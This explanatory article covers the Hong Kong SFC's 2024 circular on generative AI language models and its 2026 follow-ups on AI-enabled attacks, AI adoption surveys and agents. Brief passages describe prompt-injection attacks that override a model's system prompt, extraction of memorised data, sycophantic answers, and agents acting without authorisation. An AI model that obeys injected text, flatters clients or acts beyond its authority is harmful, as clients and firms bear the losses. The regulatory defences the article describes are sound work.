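# The Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission's 2024 circular on generative AI language models

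## What is the circular, whom does it bind and whom does it hold responsible?

On 12 November 2024 the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the statutory regulator of Hong Kong's securities and futures markets, issued a circular on generative AI language models to the firms it licenses. The government had published its own policy statement on AI in finance the month before. The circular sets out what the SFC expects of firms that use these models in their regulated business. Its requirements are grouped under four core principles: senior management's responsibilities, management of risks in the model itself, cybersecurity and data, and oversight of outside suppliers. An appendix lists further risk factors.

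According to the SFC's *Licensing Handbook*, anyone who carries on a regulated activity in Hong Kong's securities and futures markets must hold an SFC licence or register with the SFC, unless exempt. Regulated activities include dealing in securities or futures, advising on them and managing portfolios of them. A company that holds such a licence is a licensed corporation. Licensed corporations include brokers, and Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing AI-Related Cybersecurity Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) also lists private equity firms, asset managers and hedge funds. Banks that deal in securities register with the SFC instead of getting a licence, and the SFC did not address the circular to them.

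A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how words tend to follow one another. When a user types a request in ordinary language, a generative model composes an answer piece by piece, in prose or computer code. This basic process does not check the answer against the facts, so a fluent answer may be false.

### The legal force of a circular

A circular is not legislation. The Securities and Futures Ordinance allows the SFC to publish codes of conduct and, more broadly, guidelines on any matter within its functions. According to the SFC's *Codes and guidelines*, these are not subsidiary legislation, and a firm is not liable to court proceedings solely for departing from them. A circular is unlikely to have more legal force than these codes and guidelines.

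The circular's force comes from the firm's licence. A licensed corporation must remain "fit and proper", which under the SFC's *Fit and Proper Guidelines* means financially sound, competent, honest, reputable and reliable. The SFC judges conduct mainly against its *Code of Conduct* (2024). If a firm breaches the Code, the SFC must consider whether the breach reflects badly on the firm's fitness, and a court hearing a case under the Ordinance must take any relevant provision of the Code into account. The circular's Principle 1 opens by repeating the Code's General Principle 3 almost word for word, saying that a firm should have the resources and procedures it needs for the "proper performance of its business activities". If a firm deploys a chatbot without controls, the SFC can therefore treat this as a failure under the Code as well as a departure from the circular.

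Guidance also counts when the SFC decides whether to punish a firm and how severely. The SFC's *Disciplinary proceedings* lists "whether the SFC has issued any guidance concerning the conduct" among its criteria. Since the circular came out in November 2024, a firm whose model has misled clients has had little room to argue that it didn't know what the SFC expected. Sanctions range from a private reprimand to loss of the licence, and a fine can reach HK$10 million or three times the profit gained or loss avoided, whichever is higher. A firm can appeal to an independent tribunal chaired by a High Court judge.

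The SFC explicitly warns of disciplinary consequences in some circulars. In a May 2026 circular to licensed corporations on account opening, for example, it warned that failures "may call into question the fitness and properness" of a firm and its senior management. The main text of the AI circular contains no such warning, but the disciplinary criteria apply regardless.

The courts have limited the legal weight of SFC guidance. Loh and Zhao (2010), in *SFC Guidance On Requirements For Licensing Under The Law*, discuss *Ng Chiu Mui*, a case about two licensed people whom the SFC had disciplined for helping an unlicensed New Zealand affiliate to trade foreign exchange. The appeals tribunal dismissed the SFC's published answers on what the Ordinance meant as "straws in the interpretative wind". The Court of Appeal agreed that the SFC's view of the statute had no legal relevance, and found against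 the two. But Loh and Zhao distinguish guidance that purports to settle the meaning of the law from guidance on how the SFC will use its powers. The AI circular is mostly the second kind, so *Ng Chiu Mui* does little to weaken it as a statement of the conduct the SFC expects. The ruling matters more to a firm that hopes to use the circular as a defence, since, as Loh and Zhao warn, following SFC guidance does not fully protect anyone who turns out to have broken the law.

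### What prompted it

Before writing the circular, the SFC spoke to a cross-section of international and local licensed corporations about their use of language models. In mid-2024, members of AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds, had access to a draft, according to AIMA's *APAC Webinar*.

Those conversations showed that firms were using language models to answer client enquiries through public chatbots, summarise information, generate research reports, look for investment signals and write computer code. Clients talk to some of these tools directly, so a chatbot's wrong answer reaches them at once. Only staff see the others, so an employee has a chance to catch a mistake in a summary first, but may not notice the error.

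The SFC presented the circular as support for responsible use, and wrote that language models could free staff for more valuable work. It worried about how easy they are to adopt. Financial firms had used older kinds of AI for decades, but those systems needed specialists to build and run them, which slowed adoption. In the text that ComplianceDirect reproduced, the SFC reasoned that because a language model takes instructions in plain language, a firm without technical expertise may now use one before it has any safeguards in place. It also warned that users may accept a model's answers uncritically because they read as if a person had written them. Each risk makes the other worse, since the firms least able to test a model are also likely to have staff who are poorly equipped to question its answers.

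### The risks the SFC names

The SFC sorts the risks into three groups, and the first is unreliable output. A model may hallucinate, which the SFC defines as giving a plausible but wrong response. The SFC also counts as hallucination a model's tendency to echo the user's opinion whether or not it is accurate. AI researchers usually call this sycophancy and treat it as a separate fault, but the wider definition suits an investment business. A client who is convinced that a share will rise and asks a chatbot to confirm it can be harmed by agreement as easily as by an invented figure.

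Output may also be biased. The SFC traces bias to the training data, the way a system turns data into numbers before the model processes them, and the developers' assumptions and design choices. A model's performance may drift, so that over time it stops working as designed. Drift matters for the rest of the circular because it means that testing a model once before launch is not enough.

The SFC also sees a heightened risk of cyberattacks, of staff or systems accidentally disclosing confidential information about the firm or its clients, and of breaches of privacy and intellectual property law. The remaining risks come from dependence on suppliers. Few companies can develop and maintain these models, so many firms rely on the same ones, and an outage at one supplier could stop work at all of those firms at once.

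These lists are not exhaustive. The SFC tells firms to consider every risk relevant to their uses and says it will develop more specific guidance with the industry if necessary. Two years later, its chief executive, Julia Leung, said the SFC would issue more guidance as needed on AI agents, which carry out chains of steps with limited human instruction, according to 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升* (2026).

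### Scope and proportion

The circular applies to licensed corporations "offering services or functionality provided by AI LMs" (the SFC's abbreviation for AI language models), or by third-party products built on them, in relation to their regulated activities. It applies whether the firm built the model in-house, received it from a group company, bought it from a supplier or downloaded an open-source version. A Hong Kong subsidiary therefore can't avoid the requirements by arguing that it is only using what its overseas head office rolled out.

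The circular's wording limits it to language models whose use relates to a regulated activity. It therefore does not cover a trading algorithm that works on price data alone, though the Code of Conduct has its own provisions on algorithmic trading. It also does not cover a language model that helps the personnel department word a job advertisement.

The word "offering" makes it less clear how far the circular covers internal tools. Freshfields describes it as a circular on AI in investment advisory services, which is too narrow because the SFC also had other uses in view. According to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*, it covers firms that offer functions powered by language models or use third-party products built on them. This broader reading fits the circular better, because the practices that prompted it included coding and searching for investment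 signals, which clients usually don't see. MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI* also lists both among the uses the SFC acknowledges. A cautious firm would assume that the circular covers an analyst's AI research assistant.

Within that scope, a firm may apply the requirements, including the four principles, in proportion to how much harm a particular use could do and how likely that harm is. Because this depends on the use, the same model may need light controls when it condenses an internal memo and heavy ones when it drafts a recommendation to a client. The SFC generally treats investment recommendations, advice and research for investors or clients as high-risk and asks for extra safeguards. For other uses, the firm first judges what is proportionate, at the risk that the SFC will later disagree.

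The circular took effect immediately. The SFC told firms to review their policies, procedures and controls critically and to comply in full, but it recognised that some would need time and promised "a pragmatic approach" in assessing compliance. Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) reports the same allowance, and neither it nor the circular's main text gives an end date. A firm could reasonably rely on the allowance in the first months, but the SFC tied it to the time firms need to update their policies, and by the end of 2026 they had had two years.

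### Principle 1: the duties of senior management

Principle 1 makes a firm's senior management responsible for a model throughout its life. Senior managers must ensure that the firm implements effective policies, procedures and internal controls, and that suitably qualified and experienced people provide oversight. The SFC divides a model's life into two phases. Model development covers design, implementation, customisation, training, testing and calibration. Model management covers validation (checking that the model and its controls work for the intended use), approval, continuing review and monitoring, use and retirement. Many firms buy a finished product rather than develop one, but they must still manage it. Freshfields read the principle as requiring qualified people to oversee procurement as well as in-house development.

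The firm's governance framework must also identify high-risk uses, based on the possible harm to clients, particularly if the model's output is inaccurate or inappropriate. A committee that approves AI tools on cost and technical merit alone would overlook client harm, which is the SFC's main concern.

The circular requires responsible staff in business, risk, compliance and technology to be able to manage the firm's use of language models. They must have relevant competence in AI, data science, model risk management and the business field concerned. The word "relevant" suggests that the firm can spread this knowledge across a team, so a compliance officer need not become a data scientist. Legal and compliance staff must also assess whether a deployment could undermine the firm's compliance with the law and the SFC's rules.

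Specialist knowledge may be the hardest part of Principle 1 for a small firm to meet. The SFC asks firms to have it, even though the circular exists partly because language models let firms do without specialists. Large institutions lack skills too. When the SFC surveyed 20 of them in July and August 2026, they reported skills shortages among their practical obstacles, according to *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026), an article in the mainland newspaper *Securities Times* (证券时报).

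Senior managers cannot rely entirely on their staff to understand the model. In the wording that ComplianceDirect reproduced, the firm "and its senior management" should know the risks and limitations of the model and its input data. They should also ensure that the model suits the specific use given those limitations, so a general belief that the product is good would not be enough.

Under the last part of the principle, a licensed corporation may delegate functions such as validation to a group company, but it stays responsible for its own compliance with the law and the SFC's requirements. For example, if a team in London validates a model for every office of an international asset manager, the Hong Kong company can use that work, but the SFC will still hold it responsible if the model proves unfit for its clients. If the delegated work relates to a high-risk use, the licensed corporation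 must also keep sufficient management oversight and continuously monitor its own deployment.

SFC chairman Kelvin Wong extended the same reasoning from group companies to AI at an event on 30 October 2026. 证券时报 reported Wong as saying that AI can help people form a judgement but cannot bear responsibility in their place, and that a firm can delegate functions but cannot outsource responsibility. Wong said finance needs "Accountable Intelligence" and gave three tests for it. Boards and senior managers must be able to see where the firm uses AI, what judgements it makes and what risks it brings, so AI cannot remain a project of the IT department. They must be able to control it, with real human oversight of major decisions on client interests, investments, risk-taking and compliance. They must also be able to answer for it, by explaining to the board, clients and regulators why the firm uses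 AI, how it manages the risk and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

A speech creates no new duty, and most of this restates Principle 1 in plainer language. But Wong went further than the circular on staff. The circular sets a standard of competence for those responsible for the models, whereas Wong wanted employees generally to be able to question an AI's output and know when not to rely on it alone, without having to become experts. Wong also said managers may not hand responsibility to the machine on the ground that "the AI decided". *SFC主席：AI無法取代人類問責* (李, 2026) reports that Wong made a similar point at a private wealth management summit days later, saying that machines cannot bear responsibility for consequences.

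The SFC can easily identify the individuals concerned because licensed corporations already appoint Managers-In-Charge, who answer for core functions including key business lines, risk management, compliance and information technology. These match the four areas in which Principle 1 requires competence, and the SFC can discipline the managers as well as the firm. Linklaters' *Navigating senior management accountability in large financial institutions* (2025) describes two actions from September 2025. The SFC suspended a former responsible officer of an asset manager for 12 months and imposed a five-year industry ban on a former executive who had run Pan-Asia equities at an international investment bank. Neither knew of or took part in the underlying misconduct, and the SFC acted solely on their failures of supervision. Neither case involved AI, but a manager who never asked what the firm's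 language model was producing for clients could face the same charge.

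## What must a firm do about the model, its security and its supplier?

Under Principles 2, 3 and 4, senior managers must ensure that the firm tests the model, protects it and the data around it, and assesses its supplier. The firm may scale this work to the risk of each use, but every use within the circular's scope requires some of it.

### When using a model becomes developing one

Some of the duties in Principle 2 apply only to firms that engage in model development. Under the circular, as ComplianceDirect reproduced it, a firm does this when it acts to "develop, customise, refine or enhance" a language model. This can include brokers that would not call themselves developers, because the SFC's examples are modest. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on extra examples. Another is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and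 gives them to the model to use in its answer. Content filtering, where software blocks certain requests or answers, also counts, as does connecting a supplier's model to outside tools, such as one that manages the standing instructions behind each request.

The development duties do not apply to a firm that uses an off-the-shelf product and only sets essential parameters. The SFC gives the example of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Adding a notice for users, or linking an off-the-shelf product to a language model without customising the rest of the system, does not count as development either. Clifford Chance notes that these products remain subject to the model management duties, so the firm must still validate, approve and monitor them.

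The distinction makes sense because a supplier can test only its own product before selling it. When a broker connects a chatbot to its own fee schedules and account rules, that combination exists only at the broker, so the supplier can't test it.

The line between development and integration "without customisation" has become harder to draw since 2024. Of the 20 large institutions that the SFC surveyed in mid-2026, 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems, according to 证券时报. If a connection lets the tool search the firm's files and answer from them, the firm is using retrieval-augmented generation, even if an employee switched it on from a menu. The firm could also describe this as integrating the product "without customisation", and the main text of the circular does not settle which description prevails. It is safer to treat the use of any tool that answers from the firm's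 own documents as development.

A firm that only buys products will in practice still have to test them. It could argue otherwise, because the SFC's definitions put testing under development, but they put validation under management. Validation has to show that the product works for the intended use, and the firm can hardly show that without trying it out.

### Principle 2: checking the model

A firm that develops a model should separate the people who build it from those who validate, approve and monitor it. Builders tend to test for the problems they already had in mind. The SFC asks for this separation "where practicable", taking into account how the model is used and the risk involved, which gives a firm with a single technology manager some leeway. Such a firm could have a compliance colleague or a group company validate the model.

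The firm must validate the model before approval and again after any material change to its design, assumptions, input, calculations or output. Validation must also test whether the controls on cybersecurity and data work. The circular does not limit revalidation to changes the firm itself makes, so the firm should also validate a product again if the supplier replaces the model behind it and the change is material. With an online service, the firm may not notice the change. It can ask for a contractual right to advance notice and rerun a fixed set of test questions at intervals, though the circular requires neither.

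The SFC wants firms to test the performance of the whole system, from what the user types to what the system shows, including every component in between. Suppose a client asks a chatbot about a dealing fee. The system searches for a document, the model writes an answer from it and a filter checks the wording. If the search finds last year's price list, the chatbot may give the wrong fee even though the model used the document correctly, and a test of the model alone would miss the error.

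After launch, the firm must keep checking that the model is fit for purpose, particularly after markets or the economy shift or the firm fine-tunes the model on new data. It must also document its validation and monitoring, and any testing and calibration. Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models* advises firms to keep proper records even though the SFC has promised to be pragmatic. Without them, a firm would struggle to show an inspector that it had made a reasonable judgement about a tool that later failed.

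The SFC sets no minimum accuracy in the circular's main text, so each firm has to decide how many errors it can accept in a given use. Firms should take particular care over hallucination. The SFC warns that products marketed as free of hallucination have limitations, and it tells firms to assess them thoroughly. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) repeats this warning. A firm remains accountable for the output whatever safeguards it adopts, so it cannot use a supplier's promise as a defence when a client receives a false answer.

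If clients use the model directly, the firm must tell them prominently, on the screen where they use it, that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be inaccurate. This applies even to a chatbot that only explains opening hours, although the SFC wants more frequent notices in high-risk uses.

### Principle 3: attacks and confidential data

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so an attacker can place a command where the model will read it. FINRA's *Understanding generative AI and prompt injection fundamentals*, written for brokers in the United States, calls this prompt injection. In the circular, the SFC warns of attacks that override a model's system prompt (its standing instructions on how to behave) or trick it into giving incorrect answers. Other attacks run malicious code remotely.

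The SFC also describes attacks that extract confidential information from a model. Models can memorise passages from their training data, and an attacker who asks the right questions may get a model to repeat them. The SFC therefore wants controls on what staff and clients enter into a model, especially personal data. It also requires firms to encrypt non-public data in storage and in transit, but encryption would not protect a client's account details if an employee had pasted them into a service that later used them for training.

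Firms should periodically carry out adversarial testing, "to the extent practicable", which means attacking their own system to find its weaknesses. They must have measures to detect intrusions promptly and, where appropriate, suspend the model. A firm can suspend the model quickly only if it has already decided who may switch it off and how work will continue without it.

The SFC singles out browser extensions built on language models because they may leak data. An extension can often read the page an employee has open, which at a broker may show a client's portfolio. An employee may also install one in a minute without telling anyone, so a firm that reviews only the tools it buys would miss it.

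The remaining duties under Principle 3 concern data quality and privacy. A firm that trains a model must find and reduce biases in the training data that could materially affect the model's use. It should also consider the privacy commissioner's model framework for protecting personal data in AI. Debevoise expected some firms to need significantly larger budgets for cybersecurity compliance.

### The 2026 circular on AI-enabled attacks

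The 2024 circular deals with attacks on a firm's own models. On 2 June 2026 the SFC issued another circular, about attackers who use AI against a firm's systems in general. It covers licensed corporations, licensed virtual asset service providers and their associated entities. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) reports the SFC's concern that the most advanced models can find undetected software flaws and combine several minor flaws into a damaging attack. These models also shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so a firm that installs security fixes monthly may be too late.

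The SFC cited a 27% rise in cyber incidents in Hong Kong, from 12,536 in 2024 to 15,877 in 2025. These figures cover incidents of every kind, so they do not show how much of the rise came from AI. The models' capabilities are a stronger reason to act.

Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets out the demands in detail:

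- **Security fixes.** Firms should have a procedure for urgent fixes outside the routine cycle, and enough staff to handle a surge of them.
- **Access.** They should design controls on the assumption that an attacker may already have taken over any user, device or account. Users should have only the access they need to critical systems, and a second person should approve high-impact actions.
- **Inventory.** Firms need a list of their hardware, software and cloud services that is current enough for them to decide on the same day what to protect first when a new flaw emerges.
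- **Detection and recovery.** They should watch for anomalies in client trading and system activity, plan how to isolate affected systems rapidly, rehearse those plans and keep backups. Firms engaged in electronic trading must back up at least daily.
- **Suppliers.** They should reassess the outside companies that support critical operations in light of the new threats.

Firms should also treat emails, documents, webpages and other outside material as potentially hostile, and should not let it change system instructions or directly trigger privileged actions. The SFC had warned in 2024 that attackers could override a language model's instructions. The rule gives firms a way to limit the damage, and it matters most for tools that can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, an assistant may still summarise a malicious email badly, but the email should not be able to make it move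 money.

The SFC also reminded firms that their own language models may amplify existing weaknesses. According to Davis Polk, the SFC expects firms to address AI-specific risks within their general cybersecurity and incident response plans, in line with the 2024 principles.

An appendix to the 2026 circular lists recommended controls, which most firms may adapt to their size and exposure. The SFC generally expects full implementation from firms engaged in electronic trading, particularly large retail brokers, and from virtual asset trading platforms and the depositaries of SFC-authorised funds. Because the first category is defined by electronic trading, not size, a small online broker may also be expected to implement every control. The SFC planned thematic reviews of firms' preparedness, according to its press release in Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission Urges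 Licensed Firms To Guard Against* (2026).

In November 2026 the SFC's chief executive, Julia Leung, announced plans for a cybersecurity framework, 金融界 reported. It would set basic requirements for every licensed firm and higher ones for firms that carry more risk. The framework doesn't bind firms yet, but once in force it would presumably give small firms a fixed minimum, whereas they now have to judge for themselves which controls are proportionate.

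### Principle 4: the supplier

A firm must use due skill, care and diligence when choosing a supplier and must keep monitoring it. The firm must judge whether the supplier has the skills, resources and controls to deliver "to standards acceptable to" the firm, so it sets the standard and must be able to defend it. A&O Shearman thought firms might need further clarification of what the SFC expects here.

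Suppliers of language models often disclose little about how they built them. To allow for this, the SFC asks a firm validating such a model to assess, "to the extent practicable", whether the supplier has an effective framework for managing model risk. The firm should also assess whether the model's output and performance suit the firm's own use, and the SFC does not limit this assessment to what is practicable.

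A small broker mostly can't assess a large AI company, and this difference in wording allows for that. A broker with 30 employees can read the supplier's published safety documents and security certificates and send a questionnaire, but it has little leverage if the supplier declines to answer. It cannot inspect the training data or interview the engineers, and will probably have to accept standard contract terms. The SFC therefore expects it to investigate the supplier only "to the extent practicable". But the broker can put 200 of its clients' typical questions to the product and count the wrong answers even if the supplier discloses nothing, so the SFC still expects it to know how the product behaves.

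The circular's main text does not define "practicable", but a firm that never sent the questionnaire would struggle to argue that it could not get an answer. Testing only partly replaces disclosure, since a broker learns little from 200 good answers about rare failures or about what the supplier does with client data. For those risks, the broker depends on the contract and on limiting what the tool can access.

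There is little evidence on how small firms in Hong Kong cope, because the SFC's 2026 survey covered only large groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in the city. Lai (2026) reports in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that smaller banks could find model governance difficult. Small brokers usually have fewer specialists than a bank, so they are unlikely to find it easier.

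The SFC says a firm should also assess whether a supplier's breach of privacy or intellectual property law could seriously harm the firm, and whether the supplier has measures to protect or indemnify it against resulting claims. A firm that asks for an indemnity and fails to get one has not automatically breached the circular, because the duty is to assess. Linklaters goes a little further and advises firms to seek an indemnity where appropriate. It also expects licensed firms to pass duties down to unlicensed suppliers through contracts. A large asset manager may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small broker may have to choose among those on offer. Whatever the terms, the firm and supplier must be clear about which of them handles which cybersecurity risks.

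An open-source model may have no identifiable supplier. In that case, the SFC waives the supplier checks that are impracticable, but the firm must still meet every other requirement, including validation, monitoring and any development duties. A firm that runs such a model on its own computers can keep client data in-house, but it has no supplier to indemnify it or repair the model.

Most systems contain more than a language model. A chatbot that searches documents may also use an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so the system can compare meanings, and a vector store, which holds those numbers. A firm that uses outside components like these must assess the risk of weaknesses and data leaks at each one, and keep an inventory of the suppliers' software. If a flaw in one product becomes public, the firm should be able to tell at once from the inventory whether it is exposed.

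Finally, a firm must judge how far it depends on the supplier and plan for an interruption, particularly in critical operations. Surveys support the SFC's concern about this dependence. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that 76% of industry respondents to an international survey from October 2025 to January 2026 relied on OpenAI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Buying a second product may therefore give little protection, since it could run on the same company's model as the first. For a small firm, the most dependable backup may be a manual procedure that its staff still know how to follow.

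### An invented example: one broker, two tools

A broker with 30 employees might buy a meeting summariser, which turns recordings of client meetings into notes for staff, and use it without modification. It might also build a chatbot for its website by connecting a supplier's model to its own fee schedules, account forms and trading rules. The circular covers both tools because they relate to the broker's regulated activities.

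| Duty | Meeting summariser | Client chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Separate builders from validators | Does not apply, because the firm develops nothing | Applies where practicable |
| Validate, approve, monitor and document | Applies | Applies |
| Test end to end | In effect, through validation | Applies, including the document search |
| Tell clients that they are dealing with AI | Does not apply, because only staff use the tool | Applies |
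| Protect confidential data | Applies to recordings and notes | Applies to clients' questions and any non-public documents |
| Test against attacks | Applies to the extent practicable | Applies to the extent practicable, with greater need because outsiders can type into it |
| Check the supplier and plan for an outage | Applies; staff can take their own notes | Applies; staff can answer by telephone |

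The summariser is the safer tool for most purposes. To validate it, the compliance officer could record a few mock meetings in the mixture of Cantonese and English that clients speak, and compare the notes with what people said. The firm would also need to know where the supplier stores the recordings and whether it trains models on them. A harder problem arises later if an adviser starts to rely on the notes as the record of a client's appetite for risk, because one invented sentence could then lead to an unsuitable sale. Debevoise advises firms to check periodically that staff still use a tool within the limits the firm approved.

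The development duties apply to the chatbot because it retrieves the firm's documents. The technology manager who built it should not approve it, so the compliance officer might validate it with outside help. They would test whether it finds the current fee schedule, what it does when no document answers the question, and whether a visitor's prompts can override its instructions. The simplest way to protect client records is to keep them out of the collection it searches. Replacing a fee schedule changes the chatbot's input, so the firm must decide whether the change is material. A short retest of the fee questions would probably be enough for a new fee schedule, but a new category of documents would need fuller validation.

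Clients will also ask the chatbot which shares to buy. If the firm lets it answer, the SFC treats the tool as high-risk, and the firm has duties beyond those in the table.

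## Which uses are high-risk, and can human review keep up with AI agents?

The SFC generally considers it high-risk for a firm to use a language model to give investors or clients investment recommendations, advice or research. It is concerned that the firm may rely on bad output and recommend an unsuitable product, or that investors may read the output themselves and make decisions based on false information.

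The SFC introduces this definition with "generally speaking", so firms can't treat it as a complete list. Clifford Chance calls the named uses prima facie high-risk, which leaves a firm some room to argue that a particular use is not high-risk. A firm may also have to add uses, because under Principle 1 it should look for high-risk ones by considering possible harm to clients. Suppose a client has borrowed from a broker to buy shares and asks the chatbot how much to pay in by tomorrow to avoid a forced sale. The answer is not investment advice, but a wrong figure could lead to the forced sale of the client's whole position.

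### Internal tools that shape advice

The definition of high-risk use covers advice "to investors or clients" but leaves open whether the model must address the client directly. An adviser might use an internal tool to find funds that suit a cautious retiree, then recommend one of them. Only the adviser sees the model's output, so the firm might class the tool as internal and apply light controls. The SFC's reasoning suggests stricter controls, because the SFC fears that output will lead firms to recommend unsuitable products, which can happen whenever staff rely on a model. It is safer to class the tool as high-risk and have the adviser check its output before using it.

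The high-risk category is harder to apply to fund managers. A manager with authority to trade for clients may buy a share because a model flagged it, without giving the clients any recommendation, advice or research. The clients still bear the loss if the model was wrong. The firm must therefore decide for itself, under Principle 1, whether the use is high-risk.

### The four extra measures

The SFC lists four measures for high-risk uses, and its wording allows for others. One is to validate and monitor the model so that its answers become accurate enough for the intended use, but the SFC doesn't specify how accurate that is. Even if a firm puts 300 representative questions to a model and finds no wrong answers, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. At 1,000 client questions a day, that could still mean about ten wrong answers daily.

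The firm must also have a human in the loop to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. This is probably the most expensive measure. If clients of a broker with 30 employees ask its chatbot 200 investment questions a day, and each answer takes three minutes to check, the broker needs ten hours of staff time daily, and clients have to wait for their answers. Many small firms will find it cheaper to have the chatbot decline such questions and pass the client to a licensed adviser.

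A model may describe a bond fund correctly and still recommend it to someone who should not own it. The Code of Conduct separately requires a firm's recommendations to be reasonably suitable for the client, so it makes sense for the reviewer to check suitability as well as factual accuracy.

The third measure is to test whether answers stay consistent when the prompt is reworded, because models may respond differently to two prompts with the same meaning. A tester could ask whether a fund is "safe for a retired person" and then whether it is "suitable for someone who has stopped working". In Hong Kong it would be sensible to repeat the question in English, written Chinese and colloquial Cantonese, although the SFC does not mention languages.

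Finally, the firm must show the AI notice every time a client interacts with the model, not only when the client signs up. The circular's main text does not define "interaction", which could mean a whole conversation or each message. A permanent notice beside the chat box would probably cover both.

In the text that ComplianceDirect reproduced, the SFC tells firms to keep testing and monitoring high-risk models "even though a human in the loop reviews" their output, since newer models may bring new behaviour and new risks. Another good reason to keep testing is that reviewers can accept fluent answers uncritically, as the SFC worries users do. Someone who has approved 500 correct answers in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully.

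### Notification without approval

The circular reminds firms of an existing duty under the Securities and Futures (Licensing and Registration) (Information) Rules to tell the SFC when their business, or the range of services they offer, changes significantly. It does not create a licence or an approval procedure for high-risk models. A broker that has only executed orders would probably have to notify the SFC if it launched an AI advice service, but an advisory firm whose staff start drafting their usual reports with a model may not have changed its services.

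Law firms describe this duty differently. Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI* (2024) tells firms with high-risk uses to notify the SFC of any changes to the model. The circular does not include this requirement, and a firm that followed the advice literally would report every software update. Clifford Chance's description is closer to the text, tying notification to significant changes in the business.

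The SFC also encourages firms to discuss high-risk plans with it as early as possible, preferably while planning the business, "to avoid potential adverse regulatory implications". A firm can legally launch without doing so, but early discussion is usually worthwhile because if the SFC objects after the launch, the firm may have to rebuild or withdraw a product it has already paid for.

### The reception

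Lawyers mostly welcomed the circular. Debevoise praised its "clear and practical guidance" and expected it to influence other financial regulators. The technology news site DigiconAsia thought the SFC was "acting presciently". Freshfields described Hong Kong's framework as more prescriptive than Singapore's, which emphasised self-regulation, and more detailed than South Korea's binding rules.

They also expected it to be costly, and Debevoise thought the extra spending would continue beyond 2025. Linklaters expected the effects to reach AI suppliers as well as licensed firms, and advised firms to start planning immediately.

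These comments come from advisers rather than the firms that must comply with the circular. Law firms also earn fees from compliance work, which gives them a reason to stress how much of it there is. Members of AIMA, the hedge fund association, had access to a draft, but that does not show that they supported the final text.

### Must a person review everything?

Law firms disagree most on human review. Freshfields describes a duty to review all of a model's output before anyone acts on it. According to Clifford Chance, the SFC says this requirement may be flexible, depending on the use.

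The main text of the circular doesn't exactly match either description. The measure has no exception, but a general clause lets firms apply every requirement in proportion to risk. A firm can plausibly use that clause to vary how thorough a review is, for example by having a specialist review a recommendation of a complex derivative and an adviser quickly check a summary of the firm's own published research. Having no review would be much harder to justify, because the SFC wrote the measure specifically for the uses it considers most dangerous.

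Freshfields is therefore closer on advice that reaches clients, but its wording goes further than the SFC's. The SFC requires review before the firm relays output to the user, whereas Freshfields requires it before any action. This difference matters a great deal for an AI agent, which may search a database, run a calculation and update a record before it shows anyone anything, but hardly at all for a chatbot that only produces text.

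### What large firms told the SFC in 2026

Some large firms were already using agents by the summer of 2026, when the SFC surveyed 20 institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates. It was the SFC's first survey of AI use, and the results came out on 2 November. 智通财经's *香港证监会：人工智能应用日益普及 负责任的规模化发展仍具挑战* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news service, gives the main figures:

- 95% of respondents expected to deploy AI faster over the next 12 months.
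- 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems.
- 90% were using the most advanced models for cyber defence or evaluating them for it.
- 30% used agentic AI in their operations, and another 25% were piloting it.

The percentages almost certainly refer to the 20 institutions, because all of them are multiples of five and each institution would count for 5%. No whole number of the 78 affiliates would round to 30% or 25%. On a base of 20, six institutions used agents and five were piloting them, so the two figures differ by one institution.

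The SFC defined agentic AI broadly. According to 证券时报, the term covers AI that can decide on and carry out steps towards a goal, including by using data or tools, and can act on limited human instructions once authorised. The institutions used it mainly to retrieve information, draft content, develop software and run operational workflows, and for some trading-related activities. Autonomy and human involvement varied. The 30% therefore includes tools that gather documents for an analyst, and does not mean that six institutions let AI trade on its own.

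The survey is good evidence that large firms are adopting AI quickly, but weak evidence of compliance. The institutions were reporting on themselves to a regulator that can discipline them, so they had a reason to present their controls favourably. The published figures do not show how often reviewers catch errors or how many of the agents are put to high-risk uses. They also reveal little about small independent firms.

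Respondents acknowledged that, as applications multiplied, it was difficult to extend governance and monitoring to more of them while keeping accountability clear and human oversight in place. The SFC made this one of its four regulatory priorities, alongside investor protection, cybersecurity and resilience, and building knowledge. It said it would re-examine how accountability and oversight should work as workflows become more autonomous. According to Now財經台's *【證監調查】30%機構已用代理型AI 95%料未來1年加快應用*, Eric Yip, who heads the SFC's intermediaries division, said the SFC was considering how investor protection should evolve in selling, account opening and advice.

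### Leung's position on agents

On the day the survey came out, Julia Leung told Hong Kong FinTech Week that it is impractical for people to review every intermediate step an agent takes. An agent may take hundreds of steps in the time a person needs to read a few, and checking them all could take longer than doing the work by hand.

According to 金融界, Leung also warned that an agent working without human supervision may accumulate and amplify errors over many steps, act without authorisation, or unintentionally disrupt other institutions. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance of making at least one error in 20 steps and a 39% chance in 50. Good agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but an early error that goes unnoticed affects everything that follows.

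Leung proposed matching an agent's autonomy to the risk of its work. Firms can begin by giving agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible tasks, such as back-office processes and monitoring. They need stricter safeguards when an agent advises clients, makes portfolio decisions or executes trades.

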